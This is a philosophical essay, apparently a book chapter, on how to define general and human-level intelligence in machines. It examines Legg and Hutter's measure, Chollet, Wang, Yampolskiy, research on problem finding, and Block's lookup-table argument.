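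The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each additional bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting so that agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, do well on average. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

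Complexity here is different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment is still easy if it gives the agent full reward whatever the agent does. A problem is difficult when even its simplest good solution is complicated. Because the weights depend only on complexity, using the formula doesn't require deciding which problems are "hard", the word that caused so much trouble for Minsky's definition.

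Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess very well, but the measure gives little weight to an environment as complex as chess, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. A child could beat it at chess, but it learns simple patterns in an enormous number of environments, so it ranks above Deep Blue.

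Small improvements raise the score further. The crude learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for switching between "up" and "down", because its table doesn't include its own last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds. Both fail on a playground slide, where only an agent that looks two turns ahead will climb on purpose. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting.

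Ranking a table of averages as more intelligent than Deep Blue makes sense if "intelligent" means general, which is what the authors say they want to measure, though many people will find it odd. The ranking also shows why breadth can't be all there is to full intelligence, since the table is extremely broad but extremely shallow. It is a good reason to ask for depth as well as breadth, as Chen and colleagues did in the *Nature* comment discussed earlier.

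### A specialist against a generalist

The formula's rankings depend on how one measures complexity. Suppose there are only two environments. A specialist earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and a generalist earns 0.7 in each.

| Complexity of the two environments | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 3 bits | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

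The specialist is more intelligent in the first row and the generalist in the second, though neither agent has changed. With these scores, the generalist ranks higher whenever the second environment is at most one bit more complex than the first, and lower when it is two or more bits more complex.

An environment's complexity depends on the reference computer, because the length of the shortest program does. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of computer hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers adds at most the length of that program to every complexity, and for reasonable computers the program is short. This is a good answer when complexities run to millions of bits, but it is less reassuring here, because the simplest environments have the greatest weight and a couple of bits can reverse a ranking. A lopsided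 comparison, like the one between the crude learner and Deep Blue, should hold under most reasonable choices of computer, but a close one may not.

The measure has two further limits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Nobody knows how well people would score, either. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter admit that some learning algorithms might not be far behind a person in universal intelligence. The measure can compare the breadth of two machines, but because people may score unimpressively on it, it can't by itself define human-level intelligence.

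The formula also leaves out problem selection. The environment supplies the reward, which defines success. An agent may set itself intermediate aims, such as climbing the slide, but it never decides whether sliding is worth doing. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical use. Their definition therefore formalizes only the demand for generality.

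### Learning as the mark of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued against judging intelligence by skill. A designer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in the right knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A high score then reflects what the system was given and is weak evidence of what it can do with something new. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. A system scores higher when the tasks are further from anything it has prepared for, and lower when it needed more built-in knowledge and experience.

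Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after fifty hands while the other needs fifty million. They end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions gets little credit for playing chess, since its programmers did much of the work. The definition therefore accounts for independence, because it subtracts what the designer and the training supplied.

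The subtraction is hard to do in practice. Comparing a machine with a child would require measuring how much evolution built into the child's brain, and nobody has a good way to do that. The definition also applies only relative to a stated range of tasks, and, as in the Legg-Hutter formula, someone other than the system chooses those tasks. A program might learn new board games very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else, so human-level intelligence requires efficiency across a wide range of tasks.

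Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, separates skill from intelligence even more sharply. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* reserves "skill" and "expertise" for the ability to solve particular kinds of problem, and defines intelligence as the general ability to acquire those skills. Ordinary speech uses one word for both because people who have one usually have the other, but machines often have one without the other.

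*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Its author, Wang, argues against defining it by the problems a system can solve. If all problems require intelligence, then every computer application is AI and the term doesn't distinguish some programs from others. If only problems that only human minds can solve require it, then each problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine solves it. He adds that people rarely call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility in turn, even when the method works perfectly.

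His book offers two more cases. Students of animal behaviour call a behaviour instinctive if the species inherits it and intelligent if the individual learned it, regardless of its complexity. And if people ever met aliens, it would make much more sense to judge them by whether they could adapt to a new environment than by whether they could do what humans do.

On Wang's definition, a chess program with fixed abilities has a great deal of skill but not even minimal intelligence, so step 1 of the four-step argument is false. That definition seems too strict. A doctor who identifies a rare disease shows intelligence even if she learns nothing from the diagnosis. Wang could answer that her training left her partly unprepared for a rare disease, so diagnosing it is a form of adaptation. If so, the difference between solving a new problem and acquiring a new ability becomes quite small. Any solver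 that copes with unfamiliar problems would then have some of what he calls intelligence, and only one that handles nothing new would have skill alone.

One can accept Wang's main point without denying step 1. People aren't born able to read maps, mend bicycles or fill in tax forms, and nobody prepared our ancestors for any of these. People have such a wide range of skills because they can learn new ones. A machine that had every human skill at one moment but couldn't learn more would soon fall behind, which is a good reason for the definition of generality to include kinds of problem that nobody prepared for.

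### People are not fully general either

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites the public to try it. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy uses the joke to distinguish being human-level from being general. He considers an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, which people cannot do.

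He lists tasks that machines already performed in 2020 and that he thinks no unaided person could learn, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke. He also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut one of a baby's optic nerves and reconnected its roughly one million fibres in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure it would never learn to see as well.

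Chollet gives another example. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of towns, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest town next.

Some of this evidence is weak. Perhaps no one has learned to recognise a smoker's retina only because no one has spent years trying. Yampolskiy acknowledges this problem, and suggests estimating how long a person would need to learn a task and checking whether it exceeds 120 years. Even so, his general conclusion is surely right. Nobody can keep a million numbers in mind, and there must be patterns that no human brain could pick up.

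The conclusion defeats only a demand for universal generality. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet distinguishes *generality*, which covers the range of tasks within human experience, from *universality*, which would extend to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. Full intelligence, as human-level intelligence, requires at most generality. Since people set that standard, their lack of universality can't show that they fall short of full intelligence. Nor does it help the case for the calculator, which is still far narrower than they are.

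Yampolskiy shows that "general" and "human-level" are not synonyms. He suggests that the AI of 2020, combined into a single system, would already have been smarter than any individual person if performance were averaged over all possible problems. This would be a strange result, because no such system could have run a household or a school. It suggests that such an average is the wrong measure of human-level intelligence, and that some problems have to count for more than others.

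### General over which tasks?

If some problems count for more than others, someone has to specify which ones. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims about general intelligence have no definite meaning until they specify a *task distribution* (a list of tasks and how often each comes up), a way to score performance, and how much computing power, time and data the system may use. His definition of AGI requires, among other things, breadth (success on all but a small fraction of the tasks) and transfer (earlier tasks make later ones easier). It also requires autonomy, but this covers only carrying out goals the system is given, so it doesn't include problem selection.

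His central theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. He proves this by choosing one task that the system does well and another that it does badly. The system is an AGI under a distribution containing only the first task, but not under one containing only the second.

This is less damaging than it sounds. A distribution made up of one task has no breadth, and if that task were chess, Deep Blue would meet a requirement that Majumdar introduces precisely to exclude specialists. The proof also covers transfer only briefly, though a good score on one task does not guarantee it. The theorem shows that *some* choices of distribution change the verdict, which few people would have denied. The earlier toy case gives a better idea of how much the choice matters. If the first task comes up with frequency p, the specialist averages p and the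 generalist averages 0.7, so the specialist wins only if that task comes up more than 70 per cent of the time.

Majumdar takes a second theorem to show that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but the theorem proves this only for systems already at the limit of allowed failures. Suppose the breadth requirement tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and a system fails on 1 per cent. To push it over the limit, one would have to replace a little more than 4 per cent of the tasks with ones that it fails. Small changes to an exam could likewise fail a student who had only just passed.

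The more troubling argument is informal. Majumdar thinks "human-level" doesn't help in choosing a distribution, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of human tasks. He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems from learning theory. These show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible pattern in the data, so a method can do better on some patterns only by doing worse on others.

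The theorems are correct, but they average over all possible patterns, the vast majority of which have no order and are never encountered. Chollet makes this point in another passage Yampolskiy quotes, where he says that the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection. The complaint about human variety is fair, and it makes "human-level" imprecise, but the term is still useful. A fisherman in Senegal and an accountant in Oslo have different working days, but both talk to other people, plan ahead, find their way about, calm frightened children and cope when something breaks. A pocket calculator does badly on any list of tasks drawn from either life. So generality is relative to a set of tasks, but the sets that describe human lives give the same result in simple cases like the calculator.

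### Uneven profiles

A language model today may write competent legal prose in forty languages and then miscount the letters in a word. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman abilities with odd failures. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to human intelligence, which is "familiar" only because we have it ourselves.

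They accept that a more general intelligence achieves a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments, but they deny that anyone can turn this into a single scale without making arbitrary choices. Building such a scale would mean dividing thinking into types of task, giving each type a weight, scoring the system on all of them and combining the scores. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible Model Y would give a very different number. People would score lower on some of these scales than they expect. Our plans fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't talk to dolphins by echolocation. Judging us stupid for this would be as unfair as marking down a self-driving car for losing at chess.

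The same reasoning affects how much one can conclude from a single mistake. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program will confidently give it the wrong label. Critics have taken this to show that the program never grasped the category. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. On that reading, the error is a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and optical illusions are not usually treated as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high IQ score is poor evidence of broad ability in a machine, because the link between puzzle-solving and other abilities may hold only in humans.

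This is the most serious of the three replies because it undermines the idea that a system either is or isn't general. But it still allows us to say that people are more general than narrow machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". No person beats the calculator at everything, so the comparison needs some weighting of tasks. But a weighting that put the calculator ahead would have to give arithmetic nearly all the weight, and there is no good reason to do that.

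When the profiles are less lopsided, different reasonable weightings give different answers. Suppose a system is better than most people at mathematics, translation and recalling facts, but worse at learning on the job and handling objects. Whether it is as general as a person depends on how much each ability counts, and there may be no fact that settles that. Tests can still describe the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores and the ARC-AGI puzzles try to do this, and a later section reports the results.

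If full intelligence requires generality, a calculator or a chess machine doesn't have it, however well it performs. A critic of a broad but uneven system has to explain why a particular gap matters, since every person has gaps too. An inability to learn anything new would be a strong objection, because so much of human breadth depends on learning. Miscounting the letters in a word would matter much less, unless it were a symptom of a larger problem.

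## The case that choosing problems is missing

Suppose a water company has two machines that diagnose faults in pumps and pipes equally quickly and accurately. The first works on whatever fault an engineer sends it. The second reads the maintenance records, passes over a noisy valve that has drawn dozens of complaints, and starts on a slow loss of pressure that nobody has mentioned, because the affected pipe supplies a hospital. The two machines would score the same on an exam on reported faults, but the second seems to have an intellectual ability that the first lacks.

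The second machine both noticed a problem and selected it. To separate noticing from selecting, suppose an engineer gives both machines the same list of twelve known faults and enough money for one repair. The first machine can only pick at random, while the second weighs the damage each fault could do against the chance of fixing it. The machines then differ in problem selection, which step 2 of the four-step argument requires for full intelligence. This difference goes beyond initiative, because a machine that started work unprompted but picked faults at random would deserve no credit for its choices.

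Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, likewise holds that solving problems is a different skill from finding or defining the ones worth solving. That seems right, but playing the violin is also a different skill from solving problems, and nobody thinks full intelligence requires it. So the argument also needs a reason to think that choosing problems takes intelligence.

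*The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (Kovar, 1983) quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that knowing which questions one may reasonably ask is a proof of "sagacity and insight". Someone who asks an absurd question may lure others into absurd answers, which Kant compares to one man milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath. Choosing a good question takes knowledge of the subject, and often some idea of what an answer would look like.

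### Einstein and Infeld's remark

The best-known statement of the case comes from the physicists Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that the formulation of a problem is "often more essential than its solution". They wrote that the solution may be "merely a matter of mathematical or experimental skill", whereas raising new questions, or seeing old problems from a new angle, takes creative imagination and marks real advances in science. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, 2016) quotes the passage.

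Kovar quotes the physicist A. P. French, who traced Einstein's general theory of relativity to the simple question of why all objects, whatever they are made of, fall with the same acceleration. French thought that most people would never ask this, or would settle for a superficial explanation. Physicists had known for centuries that objects fall this way. Einstein decided that it needed explaining, which is closer to selecting a problem than to noticing one.

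The same example shows that "merely" is too strong. Einstein took about eight years to turn his question into a finished theory, and he had to learn the necessary mathematics along the way. Einstein and Infeld were also describing great advances in physics, but ordinary people have full intelligence, so it can't require the ability to ask what Einstein asked. It can at most require the kind of choice a town council makes between a school roof and a flood drain.

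### Thirty-one drawings

Psychologists have studied problem finding far less than problem solving. Abdulla searched four databases for titles published between 1950 and 2015 and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding. Much of the work on problem finding goes back to a study of art students by Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who described it in full in *The Creative Vision* (1976).

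Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi distinguished *presented* problems, which someone else poses, from *discovered* ones, which the solver has to identify. Finding the area of a square with sides of length 4 is a presented problem with a known formula. Working out how to find the area of any square takes more reasoning, but someone else has still posed the problem and other people know the answer.

In 1964, researchers brought 31 male students one at a time into a studio at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Sawyer describes the session in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each student found 27 objects, including a prism, some grapes, an old book and a car gearshift. He had an hour to move as many as he liked to an empty table, arrange them and draw them, while a researcher watched and took notes.

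About half the students quickly chose their objects, arranged them and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others picked objects up, turned them over, rearranged them, erased what they had drawn and started again. Some did this for up to 50 minutes and then had to rush to finish.

According to Kovar, the researchers measured problem finding at this early stage by how many objects a student handled, how he interacted with them, and how unusual the objects he chose were. They thought problem finding continued during the drawing, because an artist may change his mind halfway through about what the picture is for.

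Five judges then rated the drawings separately for craftsmanship, originality and overall aesthetic value. Abdulla describes the judges as well-known artists and art critics, while HKU's *Problem finding in art*, a teaching page from a Dutch arts university, calls them professors. The measure of problem finding correlated with originality at r = 0.54, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

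This is a strong correlation for a psychological study, but 31 people is a small sample. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be modest or very strong. Kovar also points out that the setting was artificial, and that nobody knows whether the students' work would have been much better or worse in their own studios.

Similar studies had mixed results. Moore repeated the study with eight highly creative young writers and eight less creative ones. The highly creative group scored higher on originality and aesthetic value, but the differences were not always significant. In music, Brinkman found no significant difference in the creativity of melodies that students composed for well-defined and ill-defined problems. Bouchard and Drauden used a method similar to the Chicago study's and found a negative relationship between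 formulating problems and solving them, whereas Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels had reported a positive one.

The study's main limitation as evidence about full intelligence is that the experimenters had already chosen the problem. They told every student to draw a still life from a fixed set of objects within an hour. No student had to decide whether a still life was worth drawing, or whether it would be better to draw a portrait, make a poster or not draw at all. The students formulated a problem within an assignment. This is still evidence that solving involves more than carrying out a plan, but it is only indirect evidence about choosing among different problems.

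### What became of the students

Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, says the researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation and asked whether they had gallery shows or dealers, had sold paintings, had work in museums, or had given up art. He describes the students who had shown a problem-finding style as far more successful. Of the 11 who had shown it least, 8 had given up art. HKU gives a slightly different account, in which Csikszentmihalyi traced all 31 and about half had stopped doing art.

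Eight out of eleven is 73 per cent, but in a group that small, that is two or three more people than if half had left. Leaving art also isn't necessarily a failure. A student who realised that he would never earn a living from painting, and trained for something else, may have chosen his problem better than anyone else in the class.

edCircuit, an education website, mentions follow-ups seven years after the experiment and again eleven years after that, and says that the problem finders were the most successful. The earlier of these is probably the one that Sawyer describes. The brief mention is thin support for the later one.

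Other traits affected the students' careers too. In the appendix to *Finding the Muse*, Freeman (1994) describes the larger project that included the experiment. He agrees that students who approached their work as discovery tended to produce better art and gain more recognition. But within a few years of leaving school, it was already clear that the more gregarious students, and those who could withstand the pressures of the art world, would fare better. Luck also matters. Kovar gives the example of Herman Melville, whose *Moby-Dick* got little recognition in the nineteenth century and became the "Great American Novel" in the twentieth. Because this happened after Melville's death, it can't reflect an improvement in his ability to choose a subject.

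Abdulla describes a later study by Rostan that compared groups that may be more informative. It looked at 80 men who worked in art or science, some critically acclaimed and the others professionally competent. When Rostan gave them tasks, the acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time finding a problem. If this result is reliable, problem finding helps distinguish outstanding professionals from competent ones. That is a reason to value it, but the competent men presumably had human-level intelligence too.

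### A stage beyond problem solving

In 1975 the psychologist Patricia Arlin made a proposal that would help the case much more. The psychologist Jean Piaget had held that children's thinking develops through four stages. In the last, *formal operations*, a person can reason systematically about possibilities, for example by varying one factor at a time to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster. Arlin called this the problem-solving stage and proposed a fifth, problem-finding stage, in which people raise general questions about ill-defined situations.

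She predicted that everyone good at problem finding would have reached formal operations, but that many people who had reached formal operations would not be good at problem finding. If she was right, solving would be necessary for finding but not sufficient, so people could solve problems well and still lack a more advanced ability, as step 3 requires.

Arlin tested 60 women in their final year of college. She gave them a problematic situation, let them ask questions about it, and sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they showed. All the women who scored high on problem finding had reached formal operations, as she had predicted.

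Kovar was less impressed by Arlin's data, because a substantial number of women who had not reached formal operations still scored in the medium range for problem finding. If finding problems requires the full ability to solve them, it is odd that people without that ability did moderately well. Both abilities may improve gradually and tend to go together. Fakouri argued that Arlin's result might reflect an improvement in the content of people's thinking, which would not require a new stage. When Cropper, Meck and Ash repeated the study in 1977, they found no relationship between problem finding and formal operations.

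The idea has survived in a looser form. Macmillan's *Cognitive Development*, a psychology textbook chapter, says that some developmentalists propose a fifth stage, *postformal thought*, characterised by problem finding as well as problem solving. Macmillan's *Postformal Thought* says more cautiously that this kind of thinking, if it occurs, appears gradually and at no particular age. That makes it less like one of Piaget's stages. It is also a poor candidate for a requirement of full intelligence, because many adults of ordinary intelligence might never reach it.

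It is also unclear whether researchers should measure the quality of people's questions or their number. Arlin scored both. Quality had a weak positive correlation with some tests of creative thinking, including one of flexibility (r = 0.26), but number had no significant correlation with any of them. Artley and colleagues gave similar tests to 84 undergraduates and found nearly the reverse. The number of questions correlated with creativity (r = 0.47), but their quality had no significant correlation with it.

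In choosing problems, the quality of questions matters much more than their number. Someone who asks fifty questions about a failing bus service may still not know which one to pursue.

### Creativity and IQ

Abdulla's meta-analysis combines the results of 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Abdulla, Paek and colleagues later published a version of this work in *Problem Finding and Creativity* (2018).

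A correlation of 0.22 means that differences in one measure account for about 5 per cent of the differences in the other. There seems to be a link, but it is much weaker than the 0.54 from the art students suggests. The average also combines very different results. By Abdulla's calculation, nearly 99 per cent of the variation among the 196 correlations came from real differences rather than chance. The correlation varied with the participants' age, the field and how researchers scored creativity.

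Many of these studies measured creativity with tests of *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. In a typical test, people list as many uses for an object as they can. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (2021), Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues had 90 sixth-graders do this for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush. The children also said what abstract figures might represent, and listed as many problems as they could, real or imaginary, about topics such as school, friends and health.

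Children's scores for listing problems had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 with their scores for listing uses, but only 0.14 to 0.31 with their scores on the abstract figures. If problem finding were closely tied to creativity in general, we would expect a smaller gap. The gap is probably there because the problems and uses tests both rewarded children for producing long lists of ideas in words. The originality of the problems a child listed also correlated with their number at 0.96 or higher, so the originality score measured little beyond how many problems the child listed.

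None of the children had to choose a problem from the list. Ashby's doodling child could fill pages with symbols before he had learned which equations were true. Similarly, a child who writes down forty problems may not be able to say which one deserves attention. The test measures coming up with possible problems, which is useful for choosing one but different from it.

Even a reliable link between problem finding and creativity would not establish a link with intelligence. Creative people may handle more objects because they are curious, patient or easily bored, and the same traits may make their drawings more original. Linking problem finding to intelligence would require evidence of how it relates to IQ, which Abdulla's average does not provide because it comes from studies of creativity. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues quote earlier researchers who called problem finding "by definition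 statistically independent" of problem solving. But researchers can't establish this by definition; they have to measure whether people who are good at one are also good at the other.

One of the methods in Abdulla's review would suit the purpose. Mumford and colleagues gave 250 undergraduates some of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern, and then asked them to invent a new puzzle of the same kind. This lets us compare solving and inventing on the same material. The published study, however, was about personality. Traits such as motivation and self-initiation helped to explain the quality and originality of the invented puzzles, which suggests that good problem finding depends partly on wanting to do it. Inventing a puzzle was also still an assigned task, which the students didn't choose.

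Knowing exactly how strongly problem finding correlates with IQ would not settle the dispute, which is partly about what "intelligence" should cover. If the correlation were high, people who think solving problems is enough could say that good solvers are also good at finding problems, so problem finding isn't a separate ability. If it were low, they could say that problem finding isn't part of intelligence. Their opponents could answer that people taking IQ tests are given every problem, so a low correlation might just mean that the tests miss part of intelligence.

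### Asking one's own questions

Some people make a stronger claim, that a system is intelligent only if it asks its own "why" questions and then tries to answer them. On this view, researchers who define intelligence as success at reaching goals leave out the most important part, which is having goals of one's own. The claim has some appeal because good questions lead to so many discoveries. But it goes well beyond step 2 and is also incompatible with step 1, since it implies that a system that only solves the problems it is given lacks even minimal intelligence.

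As stated, the claim sets too low a bar in one respect. A simple program could print "Why?" after every sentence it received and then look up the words in an encyclopedia. It would be asking questions and seeking answers, but nobody would call it intelligent for that. The questions must be worth asking, as Kant's he-goat shows, and the system must be able to tell that they are.

In another way, requiring someone to choose their own problems sets the bar for intelligence too high. A translator might spend forty years in a government office, expertly translating the documents a clerk gives her each day. She works out what an ambiguous clause must mean, finds an equivalent for a pun, and notices when a figure in the original can't be right. Her work clearly takes intelligence, even though she never chooses a document or proposes a project.

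The translator asks herself questions all day, such as why the author used one word and not another, but these arise from trying to translate the document. If a defender of the stronger claim counts them as chosen problems, then the intermediate questions of any machine that breaks an assigned problem into parts also count, and the claim no longer excludes the systems it was meant to exclude. Simon went further and held that finding problems is itself a form of problem solving, a view that a later section examines.

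Bruiger gives a different reason to take the claim seriously. A living thing depends on its environment, so what happens there matters to it, and it acts for its own purposes. A tool, he argues, has only the intelligence of whoever designs or uses it. That may be true of a hammer, but it isn't true of something just because somebody else chose its task. The translator uses her own intelligence to translate the documents her employer chose, and the employer may not even read the original language.

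### Ability and occasion

The translator does not refute step 2. Her job gave her no occasion to choose problems, but she had the ability and has used it all her life outside the office. She has decided whether to repair the car or sell it, which of her children needed help first, and whether to see a doctor about a pain in her chest.

Einstein is an especially clear example of the difference between solving problems and choosing them. In 1907, when he began to think about why falling objects behave as they do, he was examining other people's inventions at the Swiss patent office in Bern. Someone who saw only his patent work would have known that he was good at solving the problems he was given, but not that he could choose a problem as well as anyone alive.

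It is harder to imagine someone who really lacks the ability. Suppose the translator retires and turns out to be unable to decide what to do about anything. She understands that the roof leaks, her sister is ill and the library needs volunteers. She could deal with any of these if somebody told her to, but she can't see that one is more urgent than another. Her translations would be as good as ever and would still show intelligence, but most people would think that something was missing from her understanding, not just from her energy or mood. This is the best support for step 2, and it requires only that full intelligence include the ability to choose, even if a person rarely has the chance to use it.

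The same distinction applies to the Oracle of Delphi in the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. A visitor could ask the Oracle which of the city's problems deserves attention first. If it answered wisely and gave good reasons, it would be able to select problems, even though it never starts anything by itself. If it could answer every question except that one, the claim that it lacked part of human intelligence would be much stronger. Anyone who insists that it must also raise the matter unprompted is asking for initiative as well.

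A record of assigned work alone doesn't show whether a solver can choose which problems to work on. For a person, the rest of her life usually provides the evidence. A machine that has done only assigned work has no such history, so if it has never identified a problem as worth attention, it may lack the ability or may never have had the chance to use it. Testing this would require giving it several problems of unequal importance, too little time or money to work on them all, and no instructions about which to choose.

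## The case that solving does not show even minimal intelligence

In the 1970s, visitors to some American arcades could play tic-tac-toe against a chicken, and they seldom won. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had taught the first trainers of these birds, played several games against one at a conference and lost. The philosopher Marta Halina explains in *Kinds of Intelligence* that when a light flashed, the chicken pecked a switch and a computer program chose the square. The chicken got a few grains of food after the last move.

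Two centuries earlier, Wolfgang von Kempelen had shown the Viennese court a mechanical chess player known as the Turk. It beat a wide range of opponents. It could also start a knight on any square the audience picked and move it to every other square on the board exactly once. A person hid inside the cabinet with a second chessboard. When he moved a pointer to a square on his board, levers guided the Turk's hand to the same square above. The engineer Robert Willis watched the Turk several times and concluded in 1821 that a person must be guiding it, because no mere mechanism could vary its moves to suit a game of chess. Chess programs have since shown that a mechanism can do this.

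The chicken and the Turk solved nothing, so neither is a counterexample to step 1 of the four-step argument, which says that anything that solves at least some problems independently has minimal intelligence. But people who saw only the moves credited the wrong solver, and some philosophers think people could make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

Observers can usually expose such tricks by changing the situation until the performance breaks down. Without the light, for instance, the chicken would have had no cue to peck. Halina quotes the philosopher Ellen Fridland's view that "intelligence requires responding differently, if the situation were different". The machine described next would respond differently, and sensibly, in every possible situation.

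### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He used "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, which is close to minimal intelligence.

Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's lines are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence, and so on for the rest of the hour.

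This machine could reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list. He denied that the same is true of every machine. Engineers might build in general methods of learning and problem solving that let a machine reach answers they had never thought of. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it.

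A person can also seem intelligent by copying other people. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then copies the second's reply against the first, and so on, a method he found in a comic book. Anyone who watches the games will think he is a genius until they learn how he does it. They will then change their minds without changing what they mean by "genius". Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

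Block argues that the machine's lack of intelligence isn't only due to its programmers having done the thinking. If its table of conversations had arisen by cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is search the table and copy out the next line. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would consist of, though it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't require it to resemble human thought. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

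### The size of the table

Suppose a questioner can choose among only ten remarks at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to each. It needs 10 replies for the first turn. Its second reply may depend on both remarks so far, so the second turn needs 100 and the third needs 1,000, for a total of 1,110 stored replies.

A real conversation allows many more than ten possible remarks at each turn. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. The table would then need 10¹⁵ replies for the first turn, 10³⁰ for the second and 10⁴⁵ for the third. Even if each reply took up only one atom, a fourth turn would need 10⁶⁰ atoms, more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ in the Earth, and a sixth would need 10⁹⁰, more than there are in the observable universe. Block allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which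 makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing just one reply to each remark, instead of every sensible one, reduces the number to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

So no such machine could exist, and a critic may say that it therefore proves nothing about intelligence. Block answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because his opponents were defining intelligence. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, just as no bachelor could be married. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the definition, however large the machine would have to be. He adds that physics may not rule the machine out entirely. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head.

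The lookup table is a good objection to defining intelligence as the ability to give good replies, but it does little to weaken good replies as *evidence* of intelligence. We can imagine a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but that is no reason to suspect that a system which has just answered fifty questions contains one. The table's size even supports treating good replies as evidence, because it means that anything that answers well in a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up complete replies.

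In the discussion on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table as an objection to the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, and said its size didn't matter. He argued that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question, and that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. The table seems obviously stupid because we know that it only copies. A system small enough to exist has to reach most of its answers in another way, so it isn't necessarily unintelligent even if the table is.

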